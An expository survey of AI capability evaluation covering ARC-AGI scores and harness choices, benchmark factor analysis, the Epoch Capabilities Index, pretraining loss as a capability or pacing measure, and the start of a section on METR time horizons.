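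ARC Prize also had more than 400 untrained people try the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, to make sure that people could solve every one. This matters as much to the likelihood ratio as the secrecy, which is meant to keep the specialists' pass rate low. The human trials give some assurance that a general system would pass, so a failure is informative. There is no such assurance for an open conjecture, which even a general system might fail to resolve.

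### Scores on the grid puzzles, 2020 to 2026

Specialist systems did poorly at first. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. According to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the rules of the hidden puzzles should not have been. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

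ARC Prize regards this as the most useful thing the test has done so far. It argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint when models that reason at length before answering arrived, the kind that later made coding agents widely useful. If that is right, the puzzles measured something that mattered well beyond puzzles. But this is only one case, and ARC Prize is judging the success of a test it runs itself.

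ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version in March 2025. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest, in which systems run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The team had trained a model with 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. General models without those hardware limits had scored higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

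By then, keeping the test puzzles secret offered less protection than it once had. The hidden puzzles were different from the public ones but of much the same kind. ARC Prize explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The model may then have practised something close to almost every possible puzzle.

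ARC Prize believes this happened, by design or by accident, and offers one piece of evidence. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the prompt used to test Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score.

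### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to seven possible actions. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The player has to try things, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

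ARC Prize set up its own game studio and gave the designers strict rules. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also rejected a level if random play would solve it more than once in 10,000 tries.

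Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The final collection has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games are deliberately harder and use different mechanics, which should make practice on the public ones less useful.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level,

score = (h ÷ a)²

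where h is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranking person among those who completed the level, and a is the number taken by the system. If the person needed 10 actions and the system 20, the system scores 25%. If the system needed 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight and the last 6/21. A cap stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being exceptionally quick on others.

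Penalising systems for each action they take removes much of the advantage that mass trial and error gives them in open-ended optimisation. They can still compute for any length of time between moves, because only actions in the game count towards the penalty.

When ARC Prize says "Humans can solve 100% of the environments", it means that every game was finished by some people, possibly only two out of ten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A system that scores 60% on those games is probably doing better than most people would.

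### ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026

The best model at launch scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1% that spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives official results on hidden games under two harnesses that ARC Prize calls Standard and Provider Adapter.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
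|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| by August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Some of the models' methods look like real understanding of the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

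Smaller models' scores on the grid puzzles predicted little about their scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The games' harsh scoring formula exaggerates the gap, since a model that finished every level with five times as many actions as a person would score only 4%. Even so, these models did much worse on the games than one would expect if 80% on ARC-AGI-2 were a sign of general skill with unfamiliar tasks.

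At 100%, the official score can't distinguish a system that plays about as efficiently as a typical successful person from one that plays perfectly. The raw number of actions still could, much as solving speed did for the Sokoban solver.

### What each harness keeps in memory

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games, depending on what information it could retain between moves.

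Reasoning models generate private reasoning before they answer. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only any notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the earlier part with a summary.

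OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The same model had settled a longstanding mathematical conjecture and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after its training data ended. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

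GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were compacted, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness because it wants to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever builds software around it, and because its early experiments showed how misleading such software can be. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness on three public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently play some of these games, but the help it needed did not carry over to others.

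That argument is strong against harnesses tuned to particular games but much weaker against the two settings OpenAI turned on, because retaining a model's earlier reasoning is not specific to any game. ARC Prize itself predicted at launch that the most general harness ideas would end up in the companies' own products. By September it was reporting both scores.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. This is odd if the main benefit is preserved reasoning, since there should have been very little reasoning to preserve. A continuous record of the game may matter more than long thought before each move. The adapter run at high reasoning effort scored 99.9% and cost $18,817, while the Standard run that scored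 62.7% cost $26,098.

### NVIDIA's agent system

NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a full agent system with tools, lasting memory and a supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%, compared with the model's baseline of 30%.

The comparison is less direct than it sounds. The 30% appears to be Opus 5's official score on the hidden games, which are harder. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists AVO among the systems that played the public games with no time limit and have self-reported scores. ARC Prize gives no weight to such results. To show why, it has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

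NVIDIA first built AVO for an open-ended optimisation task, speeding up programs for graphics chips. AVO explored more than 500 ideas and produced code up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading program for a central step in running language models. NVIDIA says it then adapted AVO to the games by changing only the tools and evaluation. One system doing well at both tasks is better evidence of transfer than either result alone, although the people who adapted it could look at the games first.

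### Which score measures the model?

Every score reflects both the model and the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts a game's description, its images and the available actions as part of the environment's specification. Changing any of them changes the specification, even when the underlying task is the same, and a fair comparison between agents keeps the specification fixed. By similar reasoning, the scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from two different test conditions, although the games were the same.

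A tester interested in general capability can still choose between them by checking whether the harness contains any help with this kind of task. As described, the Provider Adapter contains none, and a system that could only play Go would gain nothing from it. The 99.9% therefore seems the better estimate of how well Astra plays unfamiliar games in normal use. However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves from one move to the next.

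The Standard score is better for comparing models. The three latest models in the table score within 2.5 points of one another with the adapter, but up to 31 points apart under the Standard harness, where their order also changes and Claude Fable 5.2 comes first. The Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a useful skill but only one part of intelligence.

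The choice of harness also affects how fast models appear to improve. Under the Standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The 99.9% came from a different harness, so comparing it with the 7.8% would overstate how much the models improved.

### The specialist route

People have built several specialist programs for ARC-AGI, although the secrecy and the human trials were supposed to prevent this. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that reached 35.69% on an ARC-AGI-2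 leaderboard.

Specialists were even ahead on the games for a while. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. It relied mostly on exploration to find a winning combination by chance. When the full set of games came out the following March, no leading general model scored above 0.5%. The games were different, so the comparison is loose, but a system with almost no general ability had scored well enough to be mistaken for a more general one.

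The high scores of late 2026 are harder to classify. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's official score under the Standard harness, though again on a different set of hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-2 contest and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 version ran for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet access.

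Frieder's system needs little hardware, but it is built on a large general language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters and which he compressed to fit. He built agents around the model that test guesses about a game by making a few moves at a time, and that keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. He used reinforcement learning to improve some versions, but not on the test games. The system is therefore a general model heavily prepared for one test, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices together. The systems trained from scratch score far lower.

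This weakens the objection that ARC-AGI, like Go, can be mastered with narrow skill, since the best documented entry still relies on a broad model. But the objection still has some force, because a prepared system can now score about 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Such a score is good evidence of generality only if the developers didn't prepare the system for the test, and outsiders usually can't check that. ARC Prize says its official results focus on models without special preparation, but it can't inspect what a company trained on. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) made a similar complaint about the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

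The doubt matters less for the leading models of late 2026 than for an unknown system, because other evidence makes the breadth of their abilities clear.

### Moving the goalposts

Each time AI systems have mastered a version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize has released a harder one or started work on one. This could suggest that people narrow their concept of thinking whenever a machine meets it, a possibility Shannon foresaw with chess. If no score is ever enough, the test can't provide evidence that machines think.

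ARC Prize replies that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, which by definition changes as AI improves. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No fixed set of puzzles could establish that an AI has this ability, so passing one version would not be sufficient evidence of AGI.

The reply works for the definition, which has hardly changed since 2019, but it is less persuasive because ARC Prize also calls ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. ARC Prize also looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch is partly a result of how it chose them. The 0.5% score in March 2026 showed that a gap existed, but not how large it was across everything people do.

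How long each version lasts may be a better indication. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9%, or to 62.7% under the stricter harness, in just over five months. By that measure, the gap is closing quickly, at least for tasks of this size.

The present versions don't measure whether a system gets better from one game to the next, as people do, because each game starts afresh. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests this by giving a model a long stream of tasks and comparing it with a copy whose memory is reset. With one memory method, Kimi K3.1 Pro spent 37% less than the reset copy on ARC-AGI-2 tasks it had seen, and 13% less on games it had seen. It saved nothing on tasks held back from the stream. The model had apparently remembered particular tasks without becoming a better learner, though the result covers only one model with fairly simple memory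 methods.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to address what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe the planned subject as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize accepts that AI can now work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, citing the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so the new test presumably has to require something that nobody has formalised.

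A test that asks for inventions will be difficult to score. If people have to judge the inventions, the test will have the same drawback as Hassabis's idea of inventing a game as deep as Go. If a program can judge them, developers can generate practice tasks and train on them, as they could with the grid puzzles.

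## Statistical studies across many benchmarks

For small models, a good score on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to results on ARC-AGI-3, but that comparison involved only two tests and a few models. Researchers can use the scores of many models on many tests to measure how well success at one task predicts success at others. Among language models, it usually does so quite well, though the reason is less clear.

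### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend between them, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models on each test, so differences in how widely the tests spread the scores don't affect it.

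In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test. Spearman's explanation was a general factor, g, which each person has to some degree and which every test draws on. In symbols,

score on a test = λ × g + whatever is specific to that test

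Factor analysis estimates λ, the test's loading, from the correlations between tests. If the scores and g are on standard scales, λ is the correlation between the test and g, and λ² is the share of the variation in scores that g explains. For a test with a loading of 0.8, that share is 64%.

Principal component analysis is a close relative. It looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If every pair among n tests has the same correlation r, the first component captures

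(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

of the total. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.4 give (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 46%. Broad batteries of human tests usually give something between 40% and 50%.

A large first factor doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind the scores. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern. If each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will have about half their abilities in common and correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a general factor even though no general ability exists. Dhar and colleagues trace today's arguments about general intelligence back to this dispute.

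### The same methods applied to language models

The first studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so models that were good at comprehension tended to be good at the other two.

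Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. They found a factor on which every test loaded, which they called "artificial general ability". The average loading was 0.81, and the factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. A second, smaller factor combined knowledge with reading and writing.

Later studies with other tests found a similar pattern. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75% of the variation across eight tests of Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation, with every benchmark loading on it at 0.76 or higher.

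These percentages are higher than for people, but that doesn't make language models more general than people, because the percentages depend on which tests and models the researchers include. Scores on ten benchmarks that all consist of hard written questions will correlate more strongly than scores on ten that also cover video and computer use.

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* reports that, across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics was therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test. However, Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

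### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Factor analysis needs a fairly complete table, and benchmark tables have large gaps. Old models have never taken the new tests, and nobody bothers to give new models the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way around this, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that merges many benchmark scores into one estimate of a model's capability. They assume that

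score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the capability of model m.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

Take two invented models, X with a capability of 1.5 and Y with 2.5, and two invented benchmarks.

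| | Benchmark A (difficulty 1.5, slope 4) | Benchmark B (difficulty 3, slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X (capability 1.5) | 50% | 5% |
| Model Y (capability 2.5) | 98% | 27% |

For model Y on benchmark B, 2 × (2.5 − 3) = −1, and 1 ÷ (1 + e) is about 27%.

In practice only the scores are known, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Once it has the two benchmarks' curves, missing scores matter less. A third model that was tested only on benchmark A and scored 88% must have a capability of about 2, and a fourth that was tested only on benchmark B and scored 50% must have a capability of 3. The fourth is therefore stronger, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

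The zero point and the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated the models' raw capabilities at 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points. The gap between X and Y is slightly larger than that between these two real models.

The estimates can be quite uncertain. In Epoch AI's values from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0). These ranges overlap too much to be confident which model was better. For Llama 3-70B, an older model, the range was 31 points wide.

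A merged scale is useful only if it predicts something beyond the scores that went into it. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability scores on the merged scale with their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A few single benchmarks did better than the merged scale, but on small samples.

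The distances between scores on the scale are less reliable than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 need not be equal increases in intelligence. In both cases, the statistical model determines the spacing. Epoch AI accepts that a single ECI value means nothing on its own, and it treats equal steps as equally impressive only "in theory".

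### The second dimension

Ho and colleagues recognise that a single capability score can't describe a model completely, and their prediction errors show where it falls short. Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all of its largest weights were positive.

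| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | edit code in several languages | 0.29 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | solve competition mathematics problems | 0.28 |
| SimpleBench | answer everyday trick questions | 0.27 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repair faults in real software | 0.23 |
| GSO-Bench | make existing software faster | 0.22 |
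| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 0.19 |

Benchmarks of office work, computer use and video are missing from the published list of the heaviest weights, so they tracked the general component even less closely. They dominated the second component, which gave positive weights to operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst, Greg Burnham, recognised the pattern at once, saying "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models.

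The second component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known work on coding agents. Burnham uses it to compare two explanations of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman. Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

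The correlations look much the same in a deep world and a contingent one, but capability tests are much more informative in a deep world. There, a high score on one well-chosen task is good evidence about tasks that nobody has tried, while in a contingent world it is evidence only about tasks that developers have also worked on.

Burnham suggests giving models a new test of something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it trained on. The games of ARC-AGI-3 were arguably such a test. Small models' poor results on them seem to suggest that the general component is contingent, while the leading models' quick mastery is consistent with it being contingent or not.

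### What makes a test informative

The ECI's formula resembles those of item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and admissions tests. That theory has a standard measure of how much one question reveals about a test taker's ability:

information = α² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a right answer. If every question on benchmarks A and B follows its benchmark's curve, a question on A gives 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 units of information about model X, and a question on B gives only 0.18. For model Y the order reverses. A question on A gives 0.28 units and one on B gives 0.79, although A has the steeper slope. Model Y gets nearly everything on A right, so another right answer reveals little.

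A test is therefore informative when the models in question score somewhere in the middle. A test whose scores rise steeply with capability is very precise over a narrow range, while one with a shallower slope is less precise but stays useful for longer. FrontierMath Tier 4 may have a low weight partly because most models score close to zero on it, so it can't track differences in their capability. Its weight may rise once models start to solve it.

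The same may apply to GSO-Bench, the closest thing in the table to open-ended optimisation. Its weight of 0.22 is no evidence that making programs faster is an especially good sign of general capability, at least for 2025 models. But this is a single benchmark, and weights of 0.22 and 0.30 are not far apart.

There is also a practical obstacle, because the ECI accepts only scores between 0 and 1 and a speedup has no upper limit. Someone must first convert the speedup, for example into the share of tasks on which a model matches an expert's speedup. The converted score no longer shows how far a model surpasses the expert, and measuring that was the main reason for choosing the task.

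A test that correlates closely with the general scale isn't always more useful. Epoch AI found that single benchmarks correlated with the ECI at between 0.46 and 0.96. A new test that matched the ECI perfectly would add no information to the existing tests. A test at 0.46 may be bad, or it may measure something the others miss. The correlation alone doesn't show which, so testers would have to check whether models score consistently when they repeat the test, and whether the scores predict anything else of value.

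An individual score can also be informative. If a model does far better on one benchmark than its general capability predicts, its developers have probably concentrated on that kind of task.

### Scale, populations and missing specialists

Differences in scale may inflate the correlations between benchmarks, because newer models are larger, train on more data and do better at nearly everything than older ones. Similarly, children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that within each family of models, the general component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

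Epoch AI gives the example of its time-horizon data, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. One reading comprehension benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could differ more from those on other tests. Correlations between test scores would be much better evidence of a shared ability if the models were similar in age and size. Many models also train on much the same text, and some are modified copies of others, so a study of 591 models provides less evidence than a study of 591 independent models would.

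Even if the general factor results from scale, it reflects how language models become capable. If more data and computing improve mathematics, coding and science together, a score on one predicts scores on the others. That prediction could fail as soon as a developer allocates its computing differently.

A general factor describes a population of models, not any single one. If one factor explains 75% of the differences between models, that doesn't mean 75% of any model's skill is general. Factor analysis also relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that they all lack. Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality, by contrast, can be applied to one agent without comparing it to others. Two models with the same ECI may differ considerably in the work they can do. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity show some of these differences.

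These studies omit specialist systems, which is their most serious limitation for choosing tests of general intelligence. AlphaGo and AlphaFold can't attempt a science exam or a coding task, and a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. The studies therefore measure correlations only among systems that were already fairly general.

The correlation between a test and general capability can depend heavily on which systems are included. In an invented example, five language models average 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 on general tests and score 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40, respectively, on chess puzzles. The correlation is a perfect 1, so chess looks like an ideal test of general capability. Adding a chess program that scores 100 on the puzzles and 0 on everything else lowers the correlation to −0.46.

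Real data may contain something like the first half of this example. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* groups about 50 benchmarks by which models do well on them, and lists "chess puzzles are AGI" among its findings. This is presumably a joke about how closely chess results follow general ones. If so, Hofstadter's old belief about chess holds among language models that haven't been specially trained for the game, for much the same reason that it roughly holds among people. For the likelihood ratio, these studies can show how scores vary among general systems, but they don't estimate how often a specialist would pass.

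### Batteries based on human abilities

Testers can start with a list of human abilities rather than with the abilities that vary among models. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analyses of human test scores.

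The battery has ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well in reading, writing and mathematics, but scored zero for storing long-term memories because it kept nothing from one session to the next.

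Neither the ECI nor a factor analysis would have revealed that gap, because all the models shared it. The battery would also give a specialist like AlphaGo a suitably low score, close to 0%, without comparing it with other systems.

The total score is harder to defend than the profile of separate scores. Equal weights are a convention, and a system with full marks in nine parts and none in the tenth could score 90% and still be unable to learn a job over several weeks. The list may also not suit machines, because abilities that are distinct in people may not be distinct in a language model, and a model may have weaknesses for which human psychology has no name. When Ilić and Gignac tried to group their tests into the separate abilities of the human theory, they could not get an acceptable fit, so they ended up with knowledge, reading and writing in one factor. The battery is still a better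 checklist of things to test than the benchmarks that are currently popular. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly proposes its own set of basic cognitive tasks because the popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that involves no task in the usual sense. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. He wants developers to compare how well their models predict text they have not seen. The usual measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

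loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token), summed over N tokens

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The gains look small because much of any text is either easy to predict or impossible to predict.

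OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Loss has several advantages as a capability test. Text touches on almost everything people know, so a model can't predict it well with one narrow skill. The data can stay private, no model is near a perfect score, and nobody has to decide which tasks count.

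But pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan compared, with capability measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

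| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart in capability. Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but was weaker than both o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's own figures show a similar pattern, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 26 points apart on the public ECI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these two models differ little in loss.

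In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' improvement is not reflected in their loss. He predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and their loss before reinforcement learning, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. Leading closed models may differ. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, so OpenAI's use of code alone is less of a concern.

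Loss is also hard to compare between companies because each measures it on its own data and models divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes of the companies' curves. A company could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give any text containing that letter a probability of zero. Even without manipulation, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate model can have a higher loss if its confidence has risen by more than its accuracy justifies.

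Pachocki and Kaplan were mainly discussing whether companies should agree on limits to loss until they can monitor their models better. A measure can be useful for that without being a complete test of capability, and Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Testers still have to give tasks to the finished system, with its later training and harness.

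## Studies of AI systems at real work

Nearly all the tests described so far are scored automatically, so that a program can grade thousands of attempts overnight. Much paid work has no automatic score, so somebody has to read the report, review the code or decide whether an experiment was worth running. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do this kind of work. The systems usually do worse than their benchmark scores suggest, though how much worse is hard to determine.

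### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI systems in units of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, which took people anything from seconds to many hours. METR recorded the times of people who succeeded and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form,

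P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses.

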